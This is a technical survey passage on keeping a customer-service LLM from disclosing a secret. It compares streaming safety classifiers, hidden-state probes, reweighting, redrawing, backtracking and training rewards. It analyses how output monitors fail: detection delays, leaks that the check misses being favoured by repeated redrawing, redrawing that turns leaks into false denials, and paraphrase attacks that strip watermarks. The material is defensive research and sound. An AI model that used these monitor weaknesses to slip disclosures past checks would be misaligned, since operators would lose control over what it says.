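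*AGDecode* treats the unwritten parts of the program as holes, translates the program and the safety rules into logical constraints, and has a solver look for a way to fill the holes. It proves that this method accepts a prefix exactly when a valid completion exists, provided that the solver always reaches an answer. With a five-second limit, however, 22% to 25% of queries timed out. Rejecting the token after a timeout is safe but loses some valid programs. In the experiments, the software instead accepted the token and relied on later checks of the longer program, so a fault could stay in the text for a while.

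The model may also be unlikely to write a completion that is possible. In one program from the *ChopChop* experiments, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. The type check would allow the declaration and block the change. A valid program is still possible at that point, but *ChopChop* reports that models usually can't recover from such conflicts, and at best write useless code such as blank space or comments.

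In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) checked each token of short programs against rules about the programs' structure. Between 49% and 61% of programs were valid with a grammar check alone, and between 73% and 80% were valid with the structural check. They suspect that some of the remaining failures came from prefixes that had no valid ending, because their simple method could not go back and try a different prefix.

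### Why possibility is too weak for ordinary language

Adding more text cannot remove the faults in the C function, but it can nearly always make an unfinished sentence comply with the prohibition. For example, "Production of the Model K ends in June" could continue with "is a sentence I am not able to confirm".

A *ChopChop*-style monitor, which looks for any acceptable ending, would catch little because it intervenes only when V is exactly 1. Before any filtering, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible ending has some chance of occurring, and even one acceptable ending puts V below 1. If the rescue above has a one-in-a-million chance, V is 0.999999 and the monitor does nothing. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the sentence, but the printer maker would lose the guarantee, because V is an estimate and some answers will turn out differently from it.

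A violation in a finished sentence is harder to undo. If the assistant writes "Production of the Model K ends in June." and then apologises for saying so, the customer still knows when production ends. The judge that supplies J must count the whole text as a violation, or V will reward answers that reveal the secret and then take it back.

### Learning to estimate V

The simplest way to train an estimator is to copy the verdict on each finished answer to all of its prefixes. *Predict, Don't React* objects that this marks openings such as "The" and "I" as unsafe whenever an unsafe answer starts with them. That is a fair criticism of how developers often collect data, but the method can work if the answers occur in their natural proportions. If the assistant writes 1,000 answers that begin "The Model K will" and 350 of them break the rule, the prefix has 350 labels of "violation" and 650 of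 "compliant". The score that minimises the usual loss is then 0.35, which is V. But if developers balance the data so that half of the answers are violations, an uninformative opening such as "The" gets a score near 0.5, even if the assistant breaks the rule only once in a thousand answers.

Another option is to have a language model estimate whether the finished text will comply. *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2024) used such estimates to guide decoding toward required keywords, lower toxicity and more factual answers. This could suit a rule that the printer maker writes today and deletes next month, but it requires running a language model repeatedly during decoding. *ProbGuard* instead estimates the risk from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, which decoding already produces.

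#### Streaming classifiers

Most recent systems for unfinished text look for general categories of harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one called Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, 2026) describes making training labels by sampling several continuations of each prefix, measuring what share were unsafe, and having a language model verify the result. This is close to the calculation of V above, but its purpose is to find the point at which a text becomes unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* instead trains its model to predict the risk of the continuations. A perfect detector of the point at which a text becomes unsafe would not flag the printer sentence until "discontinued", while a perfect estimator of V could flag it at "The Model K will be".

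Zibakhsh and colleagues compared three designs on 813 unsafe responses, each labeled with its first unsafe sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model. SingProbe is a small probe that reads the numbers inside the model writing the answer. ToRA reuses that model's own weights, with small trained adjustments to its upper half, and computes the safety score in the same step as the next token. The researchers set each design's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of a sample of safe responses. They measured delay as the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe content and the first flag.

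| Check | Caught (5% limit) | Delay | Caught (1% limit) | Delay | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 | 86% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 | 3.5% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream's longer delay at the 1% limit may be partly because it waits for two unsafe tokens in a row. The thresholds did not carry over perfectly to other text. On a separate set of safe responses, the 5% setting flagged 8.6% of them with Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4.8% with SingProbe and 8.3% with ToRA.

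A delay of five or seven tokens could defeat the printer rule, because "The Model K will be discontinued" is about that long. The printer maker would have to either withhold the latest tokens from the customer until the check caught up or find an estimator that reacts before the disclosure begins.

It would also need to train the classifier on its own rule, since all three designs detect harms that their developers chose in advance. ToRA's adjustments have only 2.4 million trainable parameters, and Zibakhsh and colleagues suggest that other sets of adjustments could handle other kinds of check. They have not tested this, and their accuracy results come from one small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

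#### Early warnings and false alarms

*NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses and compared these marks with where classifiers intervened. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another classifier tended to intervene before the unsafe content appeared. *NExT-Guard* interprets this as overreaction to keywords. But an accurate estimator of V should also react early if an unsafe ending is likely, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the classifiers were predicting unsafe endings or reacting to keywords.

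A better test is to give the classifier the same opening with a harmless continuation. The Sing Team included such cases in SingStreamBench, a benchmark of 210 hand-checked responses. Some responses take the safe opening of an unsafe answer and continue it safely, and others refuse a harmful request. A classifier that reacts to the topic or to the customer's question will raise false alarms on both.

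This benchmark still suits a boundary detector better than an estimator of V. It labels every token in a safe opening as safe, even when such openings usually lead to harm, so it could penalize an estimator for correctly giving those openings a high score. A fair test of V would check whether about 30% of the prefixes that score 0.3 go on to break the rule.

### Reading the model's internal state

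A probe reads numbers inside the model called hidden states. *Kelp* (2025) describes an earlier monitor that applies a linear probe to the model's last layer and needs a label for every token in its training data. SingProbe reads an early, a middle and a late layer, combines their hidden states in a small network, and learns from one label per response.

Learning from one label per response is difficult because an unsafe response often has a long harmless opening. SingProbe's training gives more weight to the tokens that currently score highest, which in an unsafe response are usually the harmful ones. High scores in a safe response are false alarms, so training lowers them. Early in training, when the scores mean little, the method weights all tokens about equally.

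The Sing Team measured how well each check located unsafe text by its token-level AUC, the chance that a random unsafe token scores higher than a random safe one. The probe averaged 0.948 over three datasets, compared with 0.923 for the same probe trained with equal weights and 0.899 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Running the probe added less than 0.5% overhead to serving the model.

SingProbe scores well below Qwen3Guard-Stream in Zibakhsh and colleagues' comparison, but neither that test nor SingStreamBench is neutral. The comparison uses responses from Qwen3Guard's own test set. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the language model that marked where unsafe content begins in SingStreamBench also labelled SingProbe's training data. The probe in their table also uses the hidden states of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which may contain less usable information than those of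 the model used for the Sing Team's best probe.

SingProbe raised false alarms on at most 0.04% of responses to five sets of ordinary questions on subjects such as school mathematics and programming, where few answers resemble a violation. The printer maker's difficult cases are answers about the Model K that comply with the rule, so this figure is little help in estimating how often a probe would block them.

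#### Does the state contain the right information?

A probe can only use what the hidden states contain, and for the printer rule this includes whether the assistant is asserting the news or denying it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differ by a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer to the negated prompt only 45% to 58% of the time, but adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards that answer in 95% to 98% of pairs.

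The researchers traced much of the failure to late layers, which promoted words associated with the topic, such as "bird" after "cannot fly". When they stopped the late layers from drawing on earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. This is a reason to include middle layers in a probe, because they may represent a "not" that the model's answer fails to reflect. But the researchers counted any shift in the right direction as a success, and a small shift may be hard for a probe to detect. The prompts were also short and artificial.

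A printer maker could use a general signal for "this breaks a rule" if models already contained one, but a study of grammar found little evidence of a similar signal. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Candussio and colleagues used for steering, to find features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences, and then switched those features off. Switching off a dedicated error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones alone, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, clearly met all three conditions. Most of the features affected both kinds of sentence.

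Zhou and colleagues show that information about negation affects the model's probabilities, while Hardy and Padó did not find individual features reserved for errors. These findings are compatible because a trained probe can combine many features, none of which has to be specific to violations. Grammar is also a poor substitute for the printer rule, since "Production of the Model K ends in June" is grammatical. The printer maker will probably have to train a probe on examples of its own rule rather than use an existing signal.

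A classifier that reads the model's internal states without changing them may also miss useful information. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a small network on SingProbe's three layers, using the same data and end-of-text labels as one version of ToRA. On complete responses, it reached an F1 score of 72.5%, compared with 81.5% for ToRA, which adjusts the upper layers for the task. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a classifier on the internal states of complete texts, then applies it to prefixes without further training. ToRA's 19.9% result without labels inside the responses is a reason to test this method carefully before relying on it.

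### How often to check

Checking more often gives the software more chances to stop a violation, but also to stop an acceptable answer. If a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens, independently of one another, it would stop 18% of harmless 200-token answers. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores. A developer should still measure false alarms per answer, as Zibakhsh and colleagues do.

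The table assumes a 100-token answer in five sentences and a policy-reading model that takes two seconds per check, slightly less time than the fastest one in the AdaGuard comparison. It also assumes that the checks run one after another and that the customer sees each word immediately.

| Check after | Number of checks | Total time | What the customer has read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 100 | 200 seconds | Everything up to that token |
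| Every sentence | 5 | 10 seconds | The whole sentence |
| The whole answer | 1 | 2 seconds | The whole answer |

Only a probe or a similarly light classifier can realistically check every token. ToRA adds about 0.1 milliseconds per check, or 10 milliseconds over the whole answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) instead runs a small classifier at a few checkpoints, but acknowledges that the user may see some harmful text before generation stops.

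The ends of sentences are good places for a slower check. A prefix that ends with a full stop could be a complete answer, so a scorer for finished text can judge it without predicting the rest. *AGDecode* found a similar advantage in code. After `arr[i`, the solver has to consider every expression that could start with "i", and most timeouts came from situations like this. There is much less to consider once the statement is complete, so *AGDecode* concludes that checking at the ends of statements can be practical where checking every token is not.

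Such a check must cover all the text so far, including the customer's question. "The Model J is staying" and "The Model L is staying" are each harmless alone, but in reply to a question about all three printers, they together suggest that the Model K is not staying. The Sing Team labelled its benchmark by adding one sentence at a time and judging the accumulated text.

For the printer rule, the best starting point is probably to have a policy-reading model check each sentence before the customer sees it. The assistant's answers are short, so the delay is tolerable, and the printer maker doesn't have to train anything. A probe on every token becomes worthwhile if customers need to see words as soon as the model produces them, or if the software needs to steer the model away from a disclosure before the model writes it.

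## Choosing what to do when the score is high

When the policy-reading model scores the assistant's next sentence above the threshold, the software can alter the sentence, write a new one or end the answer. Each action shifts the blocked text's probability to different outputs, so the choice affects both what the customer reads and how long the answer takes.

### The mix of answers to aim for

A natural aim is to remove the violations and leave everything else as it was. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the complete answer y, and let 1[y complies] be 1 if y keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The target is

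q(y) = p(y) × 1[y complies] / Z

where Z is the total probability of all compliant answers. As *AdapTrack* (2025) explains, this target preserves the model's preferences among the answers that remain. If the model was three times as likely to write one compliant answer as another, it still is. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe q as the distribution closest to the original model among all those that never break the rule.

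Blocking a violation at the last moment gives a different mix of answers. In an invented example, a customer asks about the Model K, and the assistant begins its answer with either "Production" or "I". Most answers that begin with "Production" reveal the news, while most that begin with "I" continue with "can't discuss that".

| First word | Probability | Share of continuations that comply | Product | Ideal | Late blocking |
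|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| I | 0.4 | 90% | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

"Production" breaks no rule, so late blocking leaves it at 60%. The assistant then has to finish the answers that begin with "Production" in one of the few ways that comply, and may write, for example, "Production of the Model K is an interesting subject."

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) gives a more extreme case. A model starts half of its texts with A and follows A with B only once in 10,000 times. If a filter bans the usual continuation of A, AB makes up half of all texts, compared with 0.01% in the ideal mix.

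Kim and colleagues prove that training a model to produce q directly is impossible in general, assuming P ≠ NP. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. To choose its first tokens in the right proportions, a model trained to produce q would have to work out which puzzles have solutions before writing them. Rules about printers are presumably easier, and the theorem does not rule out good approximations. But ordinary fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so an operator who wants every output to pass a check needs software that acts during generation.

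### Reweighting the next token

If the software had the exact chance of a violation after each token, V(prefix), it could multiply each token's probability by 1 − V and reach the ideal mix. In the example, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, which normalize to 14% and 86%. Errors in the estimates change the result considerably. If the estimator put the chance of a compliant ending after "Production" at 30% instead of 10%, the word's probability would be 33% instead of 14%.

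Ahmed and colleagues estimate these chances for the ten most likely next tokens, using the sketched continuations described earlier. Each sketch is about 25 tokens long, and a small fill-in-the-blank model revises it before the classifier scores it. One sketch is a poor guide to everything the model might write, so the method also estimates how similar continuations would score:

estimated chance = score of the sketch + gradient · (average embedding of similar continuations − embedding of the sketch)

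The gradient measures how the classifier's score would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. If the sketch scores 0.80 and moving from its embedding to the average embedding lowers the score by 0.15, the estimate is 0.65. The estimate needs only one run of the classifier per sketch.

Ahmed and colleagues compared reweighting with best-of-ten, which writes ten complete continuations and keeps the one the classifier rates best. On the toxicity test described earlier, best-of-ten lowered the measure to 2.75% and reweighting lowered it to 0.25%. The difference was larger when the model rarely wrote the desired kind of text, because best-of-ten cannot help if none of its ten drafts is suitable. When the researchers reversed the goal, steering harmless prompts towards toxic text, best-of-ten succeeded 37% of the time and reweighting 88%.

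The reweighted text in that reversed test was also less natural than the best-of-ten text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a larger model, was 23.9, compared with 14.0. When steering away from toxicity, reweighting had a perplexity of 14.9 and plain sampling 12.2. In a test with film reviews, reweighting raised the average positivity score from 57 to 93 with almost no change in perplexity. The paper gives no running times, but producing ten sketches for every token must slow generation considerably.

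*Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, uses an estimator called Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model, then uses the simpler model to calculate the chance of a compliant ending. Melcer and colleagues point out that this approach needs a constraint that a finite automaton can check, such as a ban on listed words. A finite automaton cannot check the printer rule, so the approach does not apply to it.

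Reweighting can also hide the fact that nearly everything the assistant might write is a violation. Suppose the chances of a compliant ending are 2% after "Production" and 1% after "I". Multiplying these by the words' original probabilities gives 0.012 and 0.004, which rescale to 75% and 25%. These look like ordinary probabilities, though over 98% of the continuations break the rule. The software should therefore check the total before rescaling and stop if it is too low.

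### Rejecting a draft and writing another

Redrawing needs no estimate of V. The software lets the model finish a draft, then checks it. If the draft fails, the software discards it and starts again. With a perfect check, the drafts that pass follow the ideal mix exactly. The average number of drafts is 1 divided by the acceptance rate. In the example above, 42% of answers comply, so the assistant needs 2.4 drafts on average.

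Long answers take more attempts because each token is another chance to fail. If each token independently has a 2% chance of causing a violation, only 13% of 100-token answers comply, and the assistant needs about 7.5 drafts on average. If it checks and redraws one 20-token sentence at a time, each sentence needs only about 1.5 drafts, and the total falls from about 750 tokens to 150. However, keeping each accepted sentence is a form of late blocking. A sentence such as "There is something you should know about the Model K" may pass the check but leave the assistant with hardly any acceptable way to continue.

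#### Training the model to waste fewer drafts

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a copy of the model to approximate q, then redraws from the copy until a text passes. Call the trained copy a′ and the mix of texts it produces after rejection q′. They prove that

KL(q ‖ a′) = KL(q ‖ q′) − log(acceptance rate)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The left side is the distance between the ideal mix and the trained copy. The right side splits this distance into the distortion that remains after rejection and a term for discarded drafts. Neither term can be negative, so training the copy to be closer to q lowers the limit on both. For the original model, the distortion is zero and the whole distance comes from discarded drafts.

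Training starts with a copy of the model that is prompted to follow the constraint, because otherwise too few drafts would pass for it to learn from. The software samples drafts, checks them and adjusts the copy to make passing drafts more likely, while keeping their original proportions to one another. As the copy improves, more drafts pass and training speeds up.

Kim and colleagues tested constraints that a model seldom meets by chance. In one experiment, a two-billion-parameter model had to write a 30-token text containing "amazing". GUARD raised the acceptance rate from the original model's 0.0023, or once in 435 attempts, to 0.416. In the other, a model had to write a very positive last sentence for a story with an unhappy opening. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, which reduced the average number of drafts from 200 to about three.

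A prompt alone also raised acceptance, but it made the texts more alike. On a measure of shared two-word phrases, the ideal mix scored 0.32, GUARD 0.34 and the prompted model 0.44. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the start. GUARD avoided this, but it had to be trained separately for each constraint, with 800,000 sampled texts for "amazing". That would be a lot of work for a rule that expires in a few months, like the printer rule.

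### Semantic watermarks as a working precedent

Redrawing sentences according to their embeddings already works in watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in machine-written text so that a detector can recognise it. *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the pattern in the meanings of sentences to help it survive rewording.

The watermarking software uses three random planes to divide the embedding space into eight regions. Before each sentence, it uses the previous sentence's region to select two allowed regions. The model then generates new versions of the sentence until one has an embedding in an allowed region. The detector later measures the share of sentences in allowed regions, which should be about a quarter in human text and far higher in watermarked text.

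If the regions were equally likely, a sentence would need four draws. In practice, generation slowed by a factor of 5.3. Hou and colleagues also reject sentences close to a boundary, since a paraphrase could move them across it. With this margin, they report an average of 13.8 draws in their results and a slowdown by a factor of 20.9 in their discussion of limitations. A safety margin around a forbidden region could slow generation just as much if many harmless sentences lie near the region's edge.

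*k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random planes with boundaries between natural clusters of sentences. On book summaries, this cut the average number of draws from 20.9 to 13.3. The share of rejections caused by the margin fell from 81% to 42% because fewer sentences lay near a boundary.

The table shows how often detectors recognised watermarked news texts before and after three programs paraphrased them sentence by sentence. At the threshold used, each detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts.

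| Watermark | Original | Pegasus | Parrot | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on tokens | 98.4% | 82.1% | 31.5% | 17.4% |
| SemStamp | 93.9% | 83.7% | 56.2% | 33.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.1% | 92.7% | 78.7% | 55.5% |

Working with meaning helps a lot, but GPT-3.5 still removed the watermark from almost half of the k-SemStamp texts. The encoder also has to suit the subject. When the researchers applied an encoder trained on news to book summaries, detection after Parrot's paraphrases fell from 86.3% to 65.5%.

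Newer watermarks are tested against harder attacks. *SemField* (2026) distinguishes rewording each sentence from rewriting a whole document, which destroys the sentence structure a detector relies on. *PMark* (2025) reports detecting more than 75% of texts after GPT-3.5 rewrote whole paragraphs, an attack that defeats most earlier watermarks. *SAMark* (2026) is also designed to survive paragraph-level rewriting, but it still needs several candidates for each sentence and changes the mix of texts the model produces.

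These systems show that redrawing sentences based on their meaning is practical, at least where a delay is acceptable. A prohibition is harder to enforce than a watermark because one wrong sentence is enough to reveal the news about the Model K, while a watermark detector combines evidence from many sentences and can tolerate a few in the wrong region. The watermark's regions are also unrelated to the subject, so the model can usually find another suitable sentence, whereas a prohibition may rule out exactly what the customer asked for. SemStamp keeps the last draft if it runs out of attempts, which would be a serious mistake in a prohibition check.

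### Going back part of the way

Regenerating a whole answer discards good text along with the violation, while late blocking discards too little. Melcer and colleagues treat these as two extremes of one procedure, differing in how far the software goes back after an error. Their method, AprAD, chooses the distance at random, favouring recent points where the model had real alternatives.

To see how it works, take the 20 sampled continuations of "The Model K will" from the discussion of V, and treat only "be discontinued" as a violation. The model writes "be" with probability 0.55 and "be discontinued" with probability 0.25. When it writes "be discontinued", the software

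1. removes that sequence's 0.25 from the model's distribution and rescales the rest, which lowers the probability of "be" to 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40;
2. keeps "be" with probability 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%, and chooses a new word after it;
3. otherwise goes back to "will" and chooses among the words whose probability has risen, such as "print" and "need".

Ideally, "be supported until 2035" would now have a probability of 40%. Late blocking gives it 55%, because every blocked answer turns into this one. AprAD gives it 48%, which is closer to the ideal, because some of the blocked probability goes to answers that don't start with "be". Words that were almost certain stay in place, because removing one sequence hardly changes their probability.

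Melcer and colleagues tested this method by having a seven-billion-parameter model write texts without a given vowel. They compared the method with late blocking and with ASAp, which also removes each failed sequence from the distribution but restarts from the beginning. People rated the quality of 25 texts from each method and whether each text followed the spirit of the rule. The last column shows how many times the software ran the model for each token it kept.

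| Method | Quality (1–5) | Spirit of the rule (1–3) | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Late blocking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Late blocking avoided the banned letter by misspelling words, such as "unches" for "inches", or by using Cyrillic lookalikes. ASAp often reached its limit of 2,000 model runs after generating only a word or two. AprAD usually found ordinary words without the letter.

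The methods differed less where errors were rarer. In a programming test, the researchers used a checker to catch calls to functions that don't exist. Among the tasks where the filters made a difference, a 15-billion-parameter model solved 21.4% at the first attempt without a filter, 22.1% with late blocking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed only 8% more model runs than plain generation.

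These tests all use checks that can detect an error as soon as it appears. AprAD also assumes that later text cannot undo an error, which is reasonable for a finished sentence but not for a fragment. The printer maker could apply AprAD after a policy-reading model rejects a sentence, as long as the customer hasn't seen it yet. Melcer and colleagues did not test AprAD on rules about meaning.

### Comparing several drafts as they grow

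Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many unfinished drafts at once. The software extends each draft, weights it by its estimated chance of complying, then copies the drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies this method to language models.

With 100 drafts in the earlier example, about 60 would begin with "Production" and 40 with "I". Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the two groups totals of 6 and 36, so after copying, about 14 drafts begin with "Production" and 86 with "I", which is again the ideal mix. Unlike redrawing, this method shifts effort away from a bad opening before the model has finished the answer.

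Ahmed and colleagues list several drawbacks. The method may need very many drafts, and after a few rounds most of the weight may belong to only a few of them. Copying those few removes the variety that made keeping many drafts useful. Running 100 drafts in parallel would probably be excessive for a short answer about a printer.

Tree search instead returns repeatedly to promising points and explores what could follow. *SEM-CTRL* combines it with formal rules. In one task, a model has to plan how to rearrange a set of blocks, and the rules forbid impossible moves, such as picking up a block while already holding one. The software

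1. follows the tree from the start of the plan, preferring choices that have led to good plans before or that it has seldom tried;
2. adds only next tokens that the rules allow, usually between one and 15;
3. has the model complete the plan, then scores it by how close the blocks are to the required arrangement;
4. passes the score back along the path, so that later attempts favour better choices.

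The rules alone are not enough, because a model can pick up and put down the same block forever without breaking them. The table shows the share of 50 block problems that two models solved.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time, no rules | 0% | 30% |
| Most likely permitted token each time | 6% | 40% |
| Best of several drafts, with rules | 56% | 90% |
| Tree search, checking only the plan's grammar | 38% | 62% |
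| Tree search with all the rules | 76% | 98% |

With SEM-CTRL, the larger model solved 96.7% of the full set of 600 problems, compared with 94.5% for the reasoning model o1-preview. The later published version of *SEM-CTRL* also reports beating the newer o4-mini. Checking the rules took an average of 36 seconds per problem.

The printer maker would need to give a search a measure of success as well as a rule, because an assistant that talked only about the weather would satisfy a prohibition check. SEM-CTRL's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it relies on rules written in formal logic. A search that used a learned violation score instead would also be good at finding texts that the scorer wrongly accepts.

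### Redrawing can favour the check's mistakes

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can still produce bad outputs if its filter misjudges them. How much this matters depends on how often the model's drafts break the rule.

Suppose a check catches 95% of violations and wrongly rejects 2% of compliant drafts, and the software redraws until one passes. If v is the share of drafts that violate the rule, then

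share of violations among accepted drafts = 0.05v / [0.05v + 0.98(1 − v)]

If half of 1,000 drafts violate the prohibition, the check passes 25 of the 500 violations and 490 of the 500 compliant drafts, so about 5% of the accepted drafts are violations. If 95% of the drafts violate it, the check passes about 48 of the 950 violations and 49 of the 50 compliant drafts, so almost half of the accepted drafts reveal the secret.

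| Drafts that violate | Average number of drafts | Violations sent, redrawing until one passes | Violations sent, refusing after one rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 10.4 | 49% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 16.9 | 83% | 5.0% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. It divides the odds of a violation by about 20, which is enough if the odds start at one to one but not if they start at 19 to one. Each redraw gives the model another chance to produce a violation that the check misses. The risk is greatest when a customer asks directly about the Model K, the kind of situation where Rana found that high semantic pressure made instructions fail.

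Reweighting and sequential Monte Carlo aim for the same mix of answers as redrawing, so if they use the same imperfect check, that mix contains the same violations. GUARD would reach the mix with fewer drafts, but the violations would still be in it. A test would not reveal them if it graded answers with the same classifier used for the check, as Ahmed and colleagues' toxicity experiment did.

Limiting the number of drafts reduces how many customers receive a violation. When 95% of drafts violate the rule, allowing one draft before a refusal sends a violation to about 5% of customers, allowing three sends one to 13%, and allowing ten sends one to 31%. With a single draft, however, 90% of customers get a refusal. That is a good tradeoff for the printer rule, since a refusal is usually the right answer.

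Changing the drafts is better still. After a rejection, the software could remove the internal notice from the prompt, or tell the model to say that the subject is closed. If this lowers the share of violating drafts from 95% to 50%, violations among accepted answers fall from 49% to 5%, and the assistant needs fewer attempts. This would change the model's original mix of answers, but there is little reason to preserve a mix that mostly breaks the rule.

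A second judge could also help if it made different mistakes. If 95% of drafts violate the prohibition, adding an equally accurate and independent judge would reduce violations among accepted answers from 49% to about 5%. But real judges are likely to miss some of the same violations. If both often miss the hint about spare parts, redrawing will tend to produce answers that contain it.

### When no truthful answer complies

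Suppose a customer asks, "Will the Model K be discontinued?" The true answer is yes, but the rule forbids saying so. Redrawing can then make the assistant lie more often. Suppose 97% of its drafts reveal the news, 2% deny it and 1% decline to discuss it. A perfect check that applies the rule literally removes only the drafts that reveal the news, so false denials rise from 2% of answers to two-thirds.

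The repaired rule prevents this by also forbidding the denial. That leaves only the refusal, which the model would take 100 drafts on average to write, so the printer maker should write a refusal in advance and send it after one rejection, or after a second attempt with a changed prompt also fails. The software should exempt this fixed message from the check, because a false alarm would leave the assistant with nothing to send.

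Refusing only questions about the Model K can reveal the secret, so a safer policy is to decline all questions about whether any model will remain on sale. The software should recognise these questions before the model writes an answer, since a refusal that appears only after a high violation score depends on the secret. The delay can also reveal the secret if questions about the Model K take ten seconds while the software discards drafts and questions about the Model J take one.

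The refusal can replace only part of the answer. If the customer also asks how to clean the print head, the assistant can explain that and use the fixed message only for the question about the printer's future. It should also tell the customer who can answer that question, such as the sales team, so that a company about to order 200 Model K printers knows not to rely on the assistant for this.

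## Training on the task and the prohibition together

If the assistant rarely drafts a violation, there are fewer for a check to catch. Conjunctive supervision is meant to make violations rare by counting an answer as correct during training only if it does the task and satisfies every constraint.

### Two ways to turn verdicts into a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a checker gives each of n conditions a verdict v, which is 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the verdicts, and a fractional reward averages them:

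all-or-nothing reward = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

fractional reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose the printer assistant's answers have to meet ten conditions. One is to deal with the customer's question, one is the Model K rule, and eight cover things like length and tone. An answer that reveals the news but meets the other nine conditions gets a fractional reward of 0.9. An answer that keeps the secret but is too long and omits the greeting gets 0.8, so training favours the leak. The all-or-nothing reward gives both answers 0, which removes that preference but still penalises a leak no more than a missing greeting.

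The price is that the model seldom earns anything. If it meets each condition 80% of the time, independently, it meets all ten in only 0.8^10, or 11%, of attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely. If every answer in the group scores 0, there is no difference between them to learn from. With eight answers per prompt, this happens for 40% of prompts in this example. If the model met each condition only half the time, it would happen for 99%.

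The two rewards also differ in how much they rise on average when the model keeps the prohibition more often. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that, when conditions are independent, each one is worth a fixed share of the fractional reward, while under the all-or-nothing reward it is worth the probability that the answer meets all the others. The table applies this result to the ten conditions and shows how much the average reward rises when the model keeps the Model K rule one percentage point more often.

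| Chance of meeting each other condition | Fractional | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 points | 0.002 points |
| 80% | 0.10 points | 0.13 points |
| 95% | 0.10 points | 0.63 points |

The all-or-nothing reward therefore gives the model a strong reason to obey the prohibition only once it does nearly everything else right.

### Which reward works better

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards, and an equal mix of them, by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with each. For each training prompt, one model wrote a rubric (a list of conditions that a judge can check separately), and another model judged the answers. The test used 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by human experts. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every condition.

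| Reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best overall and on system prompts, where an operator would put a prohibition. But the test defines success the same way as that reward, which gives it an advantage, and the fractional reward did better on instructions from earlier turns. The mixed reward's reported average doesn't match its three category scores, which average 52.8. That figure would put the mixed reward slightly below the fractional one.

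*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) includes a similar comparison on three smaller models, where the difference is less clear. On the *AdvancedIF* test, the all-or-nothing reward was about one point ahead on two models and one point behind on the third. Its main advantage was stability. The fractional reward made the training of Llama 3.2 3B unstable, and the model scored 68% on a test of simple format rules, compared with 76% under the all-or-nothing reward.

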